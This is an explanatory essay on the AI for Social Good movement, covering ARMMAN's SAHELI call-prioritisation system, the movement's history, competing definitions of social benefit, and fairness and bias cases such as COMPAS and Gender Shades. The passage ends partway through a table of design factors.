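# AI for Social Good: how it defines social benefit, and the place of trust, fairness and bias in it

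## What is AI for Social Good, and where did it come from?

AI for Social Good is a movement of researchers, companies, UN bodies and charities that applies artificial intelligence to problems such as disease, poverty and environmental damage. "Artificial intelligence" here mostly means machine learning, in which computer programs pick up patterns from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The movement took shape in the 2010s, and its projects are also called "AI for Good" and "AI for Social Impact". Its members hold that the methods companies use to decide which advertisement to show can also be used to decide which patient a nurse should phone.

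### Choosing which mothers to phone

One of the movement's best-documented projects involves ARMMAN, an Indian charity for maternal and child health that runs a telephone service named mMitra. Pregnant women and new mothers who enrol get a recorded health message of a minute or two each week until the child's first birthday, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About nine in ten of them live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can persuade some to resume, sometimes just by moving the messages to a better hour, but the charity cannot call everyone. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* that about 20,000 women were enrolling each month while staff had time for 1,000 calls a week.

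Between 2020 and 2025, researchers from Google and Harvard worked with ARMMAN on a system that picks the names. They called it SAHELI, Hindi for "female friend". *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it from start to finish. The system is built around a *model*, a mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of past examples, called the *training data*. For the first field study, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, used the records of 4,238 women who had enrolled between May and July 2020. The records held what each woman told the health worker at registration (age, schooling, income bracket, number of children, who in the family owns the phone) and whether she had listened each week.

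The researchers used ARMMAN's definition of "listened", which counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she stayed on at least one message for more than 30 seconds. This yes-or-no record is the *label*, the answer that the model learns to predict. The label is rough, because it counts a woman who leaves the phone on a table for 31 seconds as engaged, but not one who hangs up after 25 because she has understood the advice. Listening is also a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. Here it stands in for the health of mother and child, which is the purpose of the service. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra calls also changed what mothers knew and did, but only in a later trial, reported in *Beyond Listenership*.

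A *prediction* is the model's output for a case whose answer nobody knows yet. SAHELI estimates the chance that a woman will be engaged next week, both with a call and without one, given whether she is engaged now. The team started by predicting who would drop out, but gave that up, partly because a list of high-risk women can be far too long for the staff to work through. A high risk of dropping out also doesn't show whether a call would help.

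In an invented example, two women have both stopped listening. A call would raise the first woman's chance of listening next week from 10% to 40%, and the second's from 60% to 65%. The first woman should get the call, because it adds 30 percentage points for her and only 5 for the second. The real ranking also accounts for effects beyond the next week, using a score called the Whittle index, after the mathematician Peter Whittle. A woman's index is the smallest hypothetical reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally attractive to the planner over the long run, so a higher index means a call to her is worth more. Each week the women with the highest scores go on the list, and an app divides it among the health workers.

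Very few women in the training data had ever received a call, so the researchers could learn little about any one of them. They pooled women with similar listening habits (into 40 groups in the field study and 20 in the working system) and estimated the chances for each group. The system uses a newly enrolled woman's registration details to match her to a group, then gives her that group's estimates. Her place in the queue therefore depends on how women of similar age, schooling and income behaved before her.

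ARMMAN is the *partner organisation*, meaning the charity, hospital, public agency or community group that brings the problem to the technical team and uses the result. As well as supplying data, ARMMAN's experts decided what counts as engagement, and its health workers helped the researchers see how network outages were distorting the listening records. When repeat calls within a few weeks proved less effective, ARMMAN's experts and the researchers together lengthened the gap between calls to 12 weeks.

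The last basic term is *protected group*, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which unequal treatment is morally or legally suspect. In India, caste and religion are obvious candidates. ARMMAN collects neither for this service, according to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), so the researchers checked education and income instead. Verma and colleagues found in 2022 that women with no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those SAHELI selected for a call. There was a similar tilt towards poorer households, which the charity wanted. These data cannot show whether the list passes over women of a particular caste. In its *Research monitoring evaluation model*, ARMMAN promises to break down its results by caste, religion and tribal status, which would require records that SAHELI's designers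 never had.

The system went into regular use in April 2022. Verma and colleagues say it has benefited over 350,000 mothers, about a third of the million that the team had expected to serve by the end of 2023.

### From volunteer weekends to UN summits

The movement that produced SAHELI began in July 2011, when Jake Porway announced a group named Data Without Borders in *Doing good with data* (Porway, 2011). He quoted the data scientist Jeff Hammerbacher's complaint that the best minds of his generation were "thinking about how to make people click ads". Porway had noticed something similar at New York's weekend coding events, where talented volunteers kept building taxi finders and restaurant apps. Meanwhile, charities were receiving more data than they could interpret. Data Without Borders planned to bring volunteers and charities together for anything from a weekend to a year. Porway insisted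 that the charities take part throughout, rather than throw their data "over the wall" and wait for an answer.

Porway wrote at the time that hundreds of people were signing up. *The Power of a Decade*, Orchi's anniversary piece for the Rockefeller Foundation, reports over 3,000 replies in the first week. Data Without Borders became DataKind, and accounts of its beginnings differ slightly. DataKind's *Our Story* dates the founding blog post to 2010 and the founding itself to 2012, but the dated announcement shows that Data Without Borders was recruiting by the summer of 2011. The organisation now has more than 30,000 supporters and volunteers, according to DataKind's *For Media*.

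Universities became involved two years later, when Velez, Gee and Ghani (2013) launched a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago called Data Science for Social Good, funded by the Schmidt Family Foundation. Their reasons were similar to Porway's: governments and charities did not know what their data could do, and too many data scientists were working to improve advertisements. The fellowship trained newcomers, whereas DataKind had relied on working professionals' spare time. The first summer brought 40 students to Chicago for 12 projects with 20 partners, including the city government, the transit authority and a school district, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Program seeks fellows, mentors and partners*. In November 2013 the organisers announced a second round at a White House event, according to the University of Chicago's *Data Science for Social Good Summer Fellowship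 to return for 2014*.

*Stepping back from Data and AI for Good* (Aula and Bowles, 2023) gives the fullest chronology of what came next. In 2014 KDD, the yearly data-mining conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, took "data science for social good" as its theme. Several histories date the movement from that conference, although volunteers had already been doing such work for three years. An AI for Good Foundation followed in 2016. By then "AI" was replacing "data science" in the names of such ventures.

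In June 2017 the movement acquired a UN home. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, with IBM, the prize-giving organisation XPRIZE and the Association for Computing Machinery as co-sponsors. The ITU tied the summit to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals, with 169 targets, that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015 for the period to 2030. The first five goals are to end poverty and hunger, to improve health and schooling, and to make women and men equal. The next five cover water and sanitation, energy, jobs and growth, industry and infrastructure, and inequality within and between countries. Goals 11 to 15 deal with cities, the way people produce and consume goods, climate change, the oceans, and nature on land. Goal 16 is about peace, justice and strong institutions,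 and the last goal asks countries to work together on the other 16.

The list gave the movement a set of aims that nearly every government had already agreed to, and researchers and companies soon began using it to sort projects.

In 2018, Google launched its own AI for Social Good programme, which brought together work already under way at the company, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held its first workshop under the same title. The second ITU summit, in May that year, led to a joint group with the World Health Organization on AI for health. The summits moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic and returned to Geneva in person in 2023, where a crowd of humanoid robots drew most of the press coverage.

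The ITU convenes the summit with the Swiss government, and sponsors of the event include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Alibaba and Huawei. At the four-day meeting in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, a keynote speaker, pointed out that 45% of main-stage speakers came from industry, while less than 10% came from academia and civil society combined.

In February 2026 the Indian government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Unlike the AI for Good summits, it belongs to a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and originally focused on the dangers of advanced AI. The New Delhi summit gave higher priority to benefits for poorer countries, which were already a concern of the AI for Good summits.

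### A slogan that became a research field

Aula and Bowles argue that "for good" began as little more than a slogan. The early organisers deliberately defined it loosely, and the term before it changed with fashion, from "data" to "data science" to "AI". Berendt's *AI for the Common Good* (2018) also traces the phrase "for social good" to data science.

Between 2014 and 2020, "AI for Social Good" went from a slogan to the name of a research field. Researchers used it as a keyword on technical papers that otherwise had little in common. Others wrote articles announcing a new field, and by 2020 there were systematic surveys of it. Aula and Bowles consider this circular, because the articles assumed the existence of the field they were helping to create. Many research fields probably start this way, but the circularity matters more here because a paper labelled "social good", unlike one labelled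 "biology", gets some credit before anyone has checked its effects.

They also argue that the movement continues an older one, information and communication technology for development. Starting in the 1980s, researchers, UN agencies and technology firms tried to use computers and telephones to help poorer countries. Two organisations have been active in both movements. The ITU coordinated the UN's 2005 World Summit on the Information Society, the older movement's main diplomatic event, and then took on AI for Good in 2017. Microsoft was among the top contributors of papers to the older movement's main academic conference between 2006 and 2017, and opened its AI for Good Lab in 2018.

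Aula and Bowles coded all 88 posts that the ITU's AI for Good blog published in 2021 and 2022. The most common topics were climate and environment and broad "grand challenges", with 12 posts each, while health had 10. Private companies appeared as partners in 55% of the posts, and IBM was a partner in 14 posts. Many posts focused on what AI might do in the future rather than what it had already achieved.

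The continuity is hard to dispute for the ITU and Microsoft. The blog count is weaker evidence, since an agency's publicity shows what it wants to promote, and almost any programme for human welfare will have posts about health and climate. The older movement also doesn't explain everything. Porway's volunteers and the Chicago fellows came out of the American technology industry and universities, and several of the fellows' first partners were local public bodies. Two traditions seem to have come together around 2017. SAHELI draws on both, since its researchers added a machine-learning model to mMitra, a textbook case of technology for development that gives recorded advice to women with cheap phones.

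The new movement certainly inherited a set of open questions. Scholars of the older one never agreed on what development is, or on which technologies belonged to the subject. AI for Social Good has the same trouble defining "good" and "AI". The older movement also lacked a convincing *theory of change*, an account of how an intervention is supposed to produce the intended social result. More telephones were meant to bring development, but how they would do so was never convincingly explained. A single project can have a clearer theory. In ARMMAN's, a phone call is supposed to lead to more listening, listening to knowledge, and knowledge to behaviour such as taking iron tablets after the birth, and researchers can test each link. Nobody has supplied such a chain for the movement as a whole.

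### Who does the work

Charities and public agencies contribute the problem, most of the data and, as at ARMMAN, the staff who act on the predictions. Universities contribute methods and students. Company laboratories have engineers and computing power. SAHELI runs on Google's cloud, and *Aparna Taneja*, a researcher's profile page at Google Research, describes a team in India that works with charities in health, conservation and agriculture. UN bodies bring governments and firms together and supply the common list of goals. Foundations pay for work that has no customer, such as the Chicago fellowship. DataKind and similar groups find technical people for charities that could not otherwise hire them.

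In practice, these roles overlap. Several of SAHELI's researchers have held posts at both Google and Harvard, some as student interns at Google, and ARMMAN staff co-wrote the papers that report how well the system works. This closeness is a large part of why the project got past the prototype stage. It also means that most information about SAHELI's results comes from the people who built it and the charity that uses it.

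## How does the movement define social benefit?

A company that sells advertising can judge a model by the money it brings in, but a charity generally can't because the people it helps don't pay for the model. Berendt points out that such projects have no market price to show their worth, so "social good" has to stand in for one. Somebody then has to define social good, and the movement has never agreed on a definition. In January 2026, *Conversational AI for Social Good (CAI4SG)*, an overview of chatbots built for social purposes, noted that the field still had no universally accepted definition.

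In practice, people define social benefit by a project's results, the UN goals it serves, the field it works in, or the people it helps.

### Results

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, define the movement's work by what it achieves. An AI system counts if people design, develop and deploy it in ways that "prevent, mitigate or resolve problems adversely affecting human life" or the natural world, or that "enable socially preferable and/or environmentally sustainable developments". By this standard, the listening figures for SAHELI are not enough, because the calls have to leave mothers and babies better off.

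Good intentions and a worthy subject are not enough to make a project socially beneficial. Floridi and colleagues give the example of software for cancer doctors that IBM trained on synthetic data and US medical protocols. It worked poorly with messy patient records and produced misdiagnoses and wrong treatment suggestions, and doctors rejected it.

Under the 2020 wording, a project could qualify by solving one problem while causing another. Floridi and colleagues dealt with this outside the definition, by noting that new harms may "offset" a benefit. In 2021, three of the four researchers and a new colleague at Oxford added a requirement to the definition itself that projects avoid creating new forms of harm or amplifying existing inequities.

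Under the 2020 version of the definition, a large benefit can outweigh a small harm, but on a literal reading of the 2021 version, any new harm disqualifies a project, however much good it does. Hardly any projects would pass, because training large models uses a lot of electricity, as the Oxford researchers acknowledge, and almost every predictive model makes mistakes that leave somebody worse off. When the researchers chose real projects, they applied a less strict rule and accepted those with little or no evidence of negative side effects.

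### The UN's goals

A definition by results still doesn't settle which problems matter. The Oxford researchers' answer was to use the SDGs, so that AI for Social Good became, in effect, AI that supports at least one of the 17 goals. They gave five reasons:

- The goals state clearly what people should be trying to do.
- Governments around the world have agreed to them, which leaves less room to argue about whose values they express.
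- Researchers already have ways of measuring progress towards them.
- Teams working on different goals can find ways to combine their efforts.
- Funders can see which goals are short of projects.

International agreement is the strongest of these reasons. Measurability is a weaker reason than it seems, because the official indicators are mostly national statistics, and a project that helps 5,000 people won't show up in them. The researchers also conceded that many good uses of AI fall outside the goals, so a project isn't bad just because it doesn't match one.

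Between July 2018 and November 2020, researchers searched for projects that met five criteria. Each project had to address at least one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), explicitly or not. It also had to use a real form of AI, have been used in the field for at least six months, have documented positive impact, and show little or no evidence of harmful side effects. The researchers excluded projects that companies ran alone on entirely proprietary systems. They selected 108 projects from a larger pool.

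The requirement of six months in the field is hard to meet, and it excludes the many prototypes that never leave a laboratory. The two criteria about evidence are much easier to meet. A website or newspaper article could serve as documentation of impact, and a project will have no evidence of harm if nobody has looked for it. Such unexamined projects are probably common, since *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing "for good" uses of AI, observes that many never have their actual impact evaluated.

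Every goal had at least one project, but the spread was very uneven. Health had the most. Climate action came fourth with 28, only four of them in the global South. Gender equality, partnerships, and peace, justice and strong institutions seemed to have fewer than five each. The researchers thought this was most likely because some problems are easier to state in a form a computer can work on. For instance, sharing out water or electricity is a problem of allocating resources, while gender equality is harder to formalise. They added that most projects adapt existing tools, which are plentiful in health.

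The SDG definition remains in use. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (2025), a study of who works on language technology for social good, uses it but warns that another definition could substantially change its findings.

### The field of application

A simpler method is to list the fields that count. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, surveyed 1,176 papers from 2008 to 2019 and declined to offer a definition. They thought "social impact" was too narrow, because much of the research has had no impact yet, and too broad, because research that has an impact may not do good. They also rejected "non-profit", because companies contribute a great deal and much transport research has commercial uses.

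Shi and colleagues chose eight fields: healthcare, transport, public safety, farming, education, the environment, social care and city planning, and work against misinformation and similar manipulation. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords from each field and checked the matches by hand, so they selected papers by subject. But they also restricted the survey to AI whose main purpose is to produce positive outcomes. They called questions about the fairness and accountability of the systems themselves "second-order problems" and left them to other surveys.

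Shi and colleagues found 18 papers from 2008 and 246 from 2019, with healthcare accounting for 32% of the 2019 total. They suggest that health and transport lead because hospitals and traffic systems already collect structured data, whereas information about social care and education often comes from interviews and questionnaires. The same explanation would fit the Oxford database. If it is right, the movement works partly where data is available, which may not be where people most need help.

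In *AI for Not Bad*, Moore (2019) calls this approach the "domain definition" and objects that it lets a project count as "good" just because it works on health or with a charity. His example is a partnership between the UN's World Food Programme and Palantir, a data company that also builds crime-prediction systems for the US government. Feeding hungry people is clearly a social good, but groups concerned with the responsible use of data protested the partnership. IBM's cancer software would also qualify under the domain definition, regardless of its effect on patients.

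### The people it serves

In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a project as part of the movement if its makers design it with the communities it affects, give priority to equity and inclusion, and aim for "measurable, long-term improvements in societal well-being". The project must address problems that others have historically neglected, particularly among poor or marginalised people. The beneficiaries they mention include homeless people, subsistence farmers, malnourished children, tenants facing eviction and new mothers in rural areas. They deliberately exclude ChatGPT and other general technology, even if it benefits society in the long run.

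Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet argue for this kind of focus in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?* They complain that most definitions are broad and aspirational and treat society as a single beneficiary, although the same system can help one group and hurt another. Their main example is automated welfare. Governments present it as an improvement for everyone, but wrong decisions do the most damage to claimants who lack the time and money to challenge them. In India, a man starved to death after a technical problem with the identity card that entitled him to food aid.

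Defining good by its beneficiaries also has drawbacks. Majumdar and colleagues' definition would exclude a vaccine-delivery model that saved thousands of children if its makers had never consulted the families. Because it requires only that a project *aim* for improvement, it would include one that consulted everyone and achieved nothing. They also found their 26 interviewees by going through the authors at the field's own workshops and conference tracks, so the label "social good" still helped determine whom they interviewed.

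### Two models for the police

Two uses of police data illustrate the differences. One is to predict where crime will happen, so that a police force can decide where to send patrols. The other is to predict which officers are likely to be involved in an "adverse event", such as racial profiling or improper use of force, so that their department can intervene. A team that included Rayid Ghani, a founder of the Chicago fellowship, published a model for this second use in 2016. Researchers have presented both uses as social good.

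| Definition | Predicting crime | Flagging officers |
|---|---|---|
| Results, 2020 wording | Counts if the fall in crime outweighs the harm done | Counts if misconduct falls |
| Results, 2021 wording | Fails if it makes policing more unequal | Counts, unless wrongly flagged officers are a "new harm" |
| UN goals | Fits Goal 16; side effects may rule it out | Fits Goal 16 |
| Field of application | Counts, as public safety | Counts, as public safety |
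| People served | Fails unless residents of the patrolled areas help to design it | Serves a neglected group, but fails if only the police help to design it |

The case against the crime model rests on a feedback loop that both Berendt and Floridi and colleagues describe. The model learns from past records that police have made many arrests in a district and recommends more patrols there. More patrols lead to more arrests, which go back into the data and make the district look worse. Arrests are a proxy for crime, and the places with the most drug arrests may not be those with the most drug use. If police were already treating some neighbourhoods more harshly than others, the model amplifies the difference. The 2021 wording then rules out the model even if burglaries fall, while the 2020 wording allows the fall in burglaries to be weighed against the harsher treatment.

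The officer model also has problems. Floridi and colleagues quote Ghani's caution about simple warning systems that count recent incidents. An officer who has used force twice in the past 80 days might be careful for the next 10, until the count returns to zero. Supervisors would see the risk score fall without any lasting change in behaviour. Flagging the wrong officer would also create a new harm, so a strict reader of the 2021 definition would have to reject this project as well.

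Goal 16 (peace, justice and strong institutions) covers both models, because its targets include both less violence and more accountable institutions, and the list of fields doesn't distinguish between them. Asking whom a project serves distinguishes them better, since the officer model is meant to protect people whom the police mistreat. But a police department is likely to be the partner organisation in both cases, and both models fail if the residents have no part in the design.

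### When two goals conflict

The crime model might serve Goal 16 while setting back Goal 10, reduced inequalities. The SDGs identify both violence and inequality as problems worth working on, which helps a funder decide whether a proposal belongs in the movement. But they don't specify how much extra inequality a given reduction in violence would justify.

Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues (2020), in *AI for social good*, recognise that helping with one goal can harm another. They advise projects to seek a net positive effect on as many goals as possible without causing "avoidable harm" to the rest, and to measure both good and bad effects on people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnerships.

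The advice works well when the team can avoid a harm by redesigning the project, but it is less helpful when there is a trade-off. Suppose farmers raise their harvests by following a model's recommendation to irrigate more, and the extra irrigation drains the groundwater that nearby villages drink. The project helps with hunger but hurts clean water. Calling it "net positive" requires a way to weigh food against water, which the SDGs don't provide. Counting the goals that benefit doesn't help either, because tiny gains on three goals could then outweigh a disaster on one.

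Such conflicts extend beyond a few cases. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) summarises work by Vinuesa and colleagues, who examined how AI could enable or inhibit every one of the goals and targets. Agreement on the goals also doesn't guarantee agreement on the trade-offs. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) draws on comparative research showing that the US, the EU and the UK weigh innovation, rights and risks very differently, even when they start from shared principles.

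### Help from moral philosophy

Some researchers have turned to philosophy for help with such trade-offs. Berendt borrows a distinction between *substantive* and *procedural* accounts of the common good. A substantive account specifies which things are good, such as health or education, while a procedural one specifies a fair way for people to decide together what is good. Most of the SDGs are substantive. Berendt distrusts purely substantive accounts, partly because the authoritarian regimes of the 20th century all claimed to serve a common good. But procedures alone aren't enough either, because a fair debate needs some rules fixed in advance, such as that citizens treat one another as equals.

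In practice, defining social benefit means deciding what the problem is. Berendt lists possible versions of "the drug problem": people use drugs, people sell them, users commit crimes, users die early, or even too few drugs are available. Each version leads to a different project. Someone who thinks the problem is drug dealing might build a model to direct police patrols. Bird and colleagues, whose work Berendt describes, took the problem to be deaths. They found that users recently released from prison were dying of overdoses, so they handed out emergency kits with an antidote, and deaths fell significantly.

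Berendt read 99 contributions to four conferences and summits on AI or data science for good and found that the vast majority worked with a single social goal. Most took their definition of the problem from the partner organisation, which usually also supplied the data. Only one contribution described an explicit process for involving several affected groups in formulating the problem. Microsoft also leaves the definition to its partners.

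Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021) come closer to a method in *How Good Is NLP?*, a paper on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They begin with three schools of ethics: *deontology*, which judges an act by duties and rules; *consequentialism*, by its consequences; and *virtue ethics*, by the character it expresses. In a survey of professional philosophers that they cite, no school had more than 26% support. They therefore suggest rating an act by all three, favouring acts that do reasonably well on each, and rejecting any act that is completely unacceptable under any one of them. By this method, the crime model would be rejected if it broke a basic duty not to discriminate, however many burglaries it prevented.

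For a finished technology *t*, they then estimate total impact by adding up its effects across different areas of life:

*I(t)* = sum over areas of (scale of use × impact in that area)

In an invented example, a translation tool benefits a million people by 2 units each, but a government uses it to spy on 10,000 people, harming them by 50 units each. The net benefit is 1,000,000 × 2 − 10,000 × 50 = 1,500,000 units. For research that precedes a product, Jin and colleagues multiply the impact of each later product by its chance of success and by the research's contribution to it. If the tool has a 10% chance of success and a piece of linguistic theory contributes a fifth of it, the theory's impact is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,500,000 = 30,000 units.

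They also consider *opportunity cost*, the good that a team gives up by not working on something better. None of the four definitions requires this comparison, so a project can count as social good even if the same money would have done ten times as much good elsewhere.

The arithmetic makes the assumptions visible, but somebody still has to decide how many units of harm surveillance does. Adding up the results is a consequentialist procedure, so the other two schools can affect the answer only through the ratings and the power to reject. Jin and colleagues say that nobody can yet calculate these quantities exactly, and they advise against using the framework where the stakes are high.

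Their checklist of five questions is easier to use. It covers who gains or loses, whether underprivileged groups benefit, whether the work serves a priority SDG, and whether it directly improves people's lives. The last question separates work that repairs problems caused by language technology, such as bias, from work on problems in the outside world. They examined papers from a leading NLP conference in 2020 and found 89 related to social good. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, which they count as repair work. Hunger, extreme poverty and clean water received little attention.

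### Is vagueness a fault?

In *"Good" isn't good enough*, a contribution to a 2019 workshop on AI for Social Good, Green argued that computer scientists rely on vague notions of good and bad and hardly discuss what "good" means. He expands the argument in a 2021 article in *Technology Ethics in Action*, which describes a "know it when you see it" approach that treats crime and poverty as bad without further explanation. He credits one exception, the research group Mechanism Design for Social Good, which aims to widen access to opportunity for communities that have historically had little of it.

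Police work is Green's main evidence. Under the same "social good" label he finds both the officer model and a project to classify gang crimes in Los Angeles, which took the police department's notoriously biased gang data at face value. "When the term encompasses everything, it means nothing," he writes. Vagueness also has a political effect, because people with power can present their own view of what is good as a neutral fact. (He argues separately that the field has no theory of how small technical reforms lead to lasting social change.)

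Shi and colleagues defend the vagueness. They believe it may be "more of a strength" than a problem, because artificial intelligence itself grew without an agreed definition, and an inclusive boundary attracts more researchers. That is a fair argument about recruitment, but it doesn't address Green's worry about the credit researchers get by calling their work good. Green wants people to state and defend their own definitions, not agree on a single one. A workshop can reasonably accept papers under a loose heading and still expect each author to define and defend what they mean by good.

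Floridi and colleagues object to dividing projects into "for social good" and "not for social good", which seems to them "needlessly reductive, not to mention subjective". They prefer to identify features that make a good result more likely, such as testing a system in small steps and respecting consent to the use of personal data. The police models support this view, since whether each one counts as socially good depends on how people build and use it. But sorting is hard to avoid. Three of the same researchers were already collecting projects for the Oxford database, which includes some projects and excludes others. Funders and conference organisers have to make similar choices.

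Moore argues that a good project should empower people, address the structural causes of oppression, and do at least as well as other uses of similar resources. On that basis he judges a crime-prediction project at the University of Southern California to be bad. He also argues that calling AI "good" hides harms and risks that all AI carries, including carbon emissions, poor treatment of the workers who label the data, and records that someone may later misuse. He thinks researchers should call their work "AI for not bad" unless they can define the good they are doing and show that it outweighs these harms and risks.

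Moore considers several objections. One is that he is fussing over words. He replies that the substance matters too, but that words shape how the public sees these systems. Another is that vague terms do no harm, since people manage well with "energy" and "manufacturing". Moore answers that a vague "good" lets people feel virtuous while they waste resources or support oppressive institutions. He also rejects the claim that "social good" is just marketing, because researchers use the term in their papers, as do funding agencies and governments.

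Moore responds least well to the objection that the label still marks a real difference, for instance between modelling disease and protecting credit card companies from fraud. He replies by renaming the field, which doesn't dispute the difference. The new name is also weak because "not bad" is still a claim about results. The team behind a crime-prediction model would need the same evidence about patrols and arrests to call it "not bad" as to call it "good".

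## Why are trust, fairness and bias placed at the centre?

A definition of social benefit covers what a project does for people, but much of the movement's ethical writing is about whether the model itself is fair, whether people can trust it, and whether it has a *bias*, meaning a systematic error or skew in data, labels or predictions that disadvantages some group. Writers give two reasons for this attention and often conflate them. One is that a project must be fair to be beneficial. The other is that making AI fair is itself the social good.

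Suppose a charity builds a tool that finds tuberculosis in chest X-rays. On the first view, the good is curing tuberculosis, and the tool falls short if it misses more cases among women than among men. On the second view, a team that only corrected that flaw in somebody else's tool would be doing AI for Social Good, and so would a team that corrected a similar flaw in a bank's loan model.

Floridi and colleagues hold the first view, since they define social good by the problems a project solves and then ask what a well-designed project needs. *Ethical AI for Social Good* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) follows them closely and makes fairness one of six components. The 2021 Oxford definition is stricter still, because it excludes projects that amplify inequities.

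The Royal Society's *AI, society and social good* comes closest to the second view. It is a note of a workshop held with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in November 2018, which covered fairness and equality, transparency and interpretability, and democracy. Although the title refers to social good, the participants mostly discussed how AI systems ought to behave. Jin and colleagues accept both kinds of work but separate them in their checklist.

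Trust matters to the argument for a more practical reason. *Trustworthiness* means the qualities of a system and its operators that would justify relying on it, while *trust* is people's actual willingness to rely on it. Floridi and colleagues argue that people won't adopt a system that lacks trustworthiness, so it can't do them much good. When doctors rejected IBM's cancer software, neither they nor their patients benefited from it.

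### A risk score and a test of faces

Two investigations of commercial products did much to make bias a public issue. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported on COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth.

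The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or above as "higher risk". They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 23% of white defendants, so COMPAS tended to overestimate risk more often for Black defendants. Among those arrested again, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of Black defendants, so it tended to underestimate risk more often for white defendants.

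Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants: 63% of the Black defendants who received one were arrested again, as were 59% of the white defendants. Both sides had a point, because when one group has a higher rate of rearrest, an imperfect score generally can't equalise both these percentages and the error rates across groups.

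*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had included too large a share of reoffenders in their two-year data by mistake. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the figures of 63% and 59% are probably too high as well. The racial gap in wrong scores, ProPublica's main finding, hardly depends on the mistake. The data also record arrests, which are only a proxy for crime, and this problem is harder to correct.

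In the second investigation, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels photographed faces male or female. They suspected that existing test sets missed errors because 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

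| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the top row might have thought Microsoft's product worked well enough for everyone. Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would still have understated the problem, because it was concentrated among darker-skinned women.

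The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had good portraits of members with both lighter and darker skin. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The study doesn't establish why. Skin colour may affect the results directly, or it may be correlated with face shapes, clothing and hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data.

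COMPAS and the face software were not social-good projects, but the concern soon reached the movement. By November 2018, participants in the Royal Society workshop were discussing well-known cases of image recognition failing people from ethnic minorities, and they worried that medical AI would inherit research data drawn largely from middle-aged white men. The following year ICML, a large machine-learning conference, held an AI for Social Good workshop. Stark, a member of Microsoft's research group on fairness and ethics, gave a keynote there, *AI for Whose Social Good?* (2019), which examined the assumptions behind prominent statements of AI ethics and argued for a wider view of who counts as an expert.

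The lesson about averages matters especially for charities. A company's customers can sometimes go elsewhere if they get bad service, but when a health programme overlooks a woman, she may never know that a model ranked her.

### Five principles and seven factors

By 2018 several organisations had issued ethical principles for AI. Floridi, Cowls and others compared them that year and reduced them to five:

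- *beneficence*, doing good to people and the natural world;
- *nonmaleficence*, avoiding harm;
- *autonomy*, leaving people able to make their own decisions;
- *justice*, which includes treating people fairly;
- *explicability*, making it possible to understand how a system works and who answers for it.

The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. They apply to any AI system, whether or not it is called socially good. In their 2020 article, Floridi and colleagues tried to find out what social-good projects need in particular. They searched five databases of academic literature between October 2018 and May 2019 and selected 27 projects, some successful and some not. From these they derived seven factors, each with a recommended practice. Beneficence has no separate row in the table below because they treat it as a precondition for the rest.

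| Factor | What designers should do | Example | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and test in small steps from the laboratory outwards | A planner of anti-poaching patrols wrongly assumed flat ground, which field tests exposed | Nonmaleficence |
| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Don't let mere correlations steer the intervention, and sometimes limit what people know about how inputs affect results | A teacher whom a school judges by pupils' risk scores could inflate their maths grades | Nonmaleficence |
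| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Consult the people affected, and let them ignore or change the advice | Software for people with cognitive disabilities lets them put off a reminder | Autonomy |
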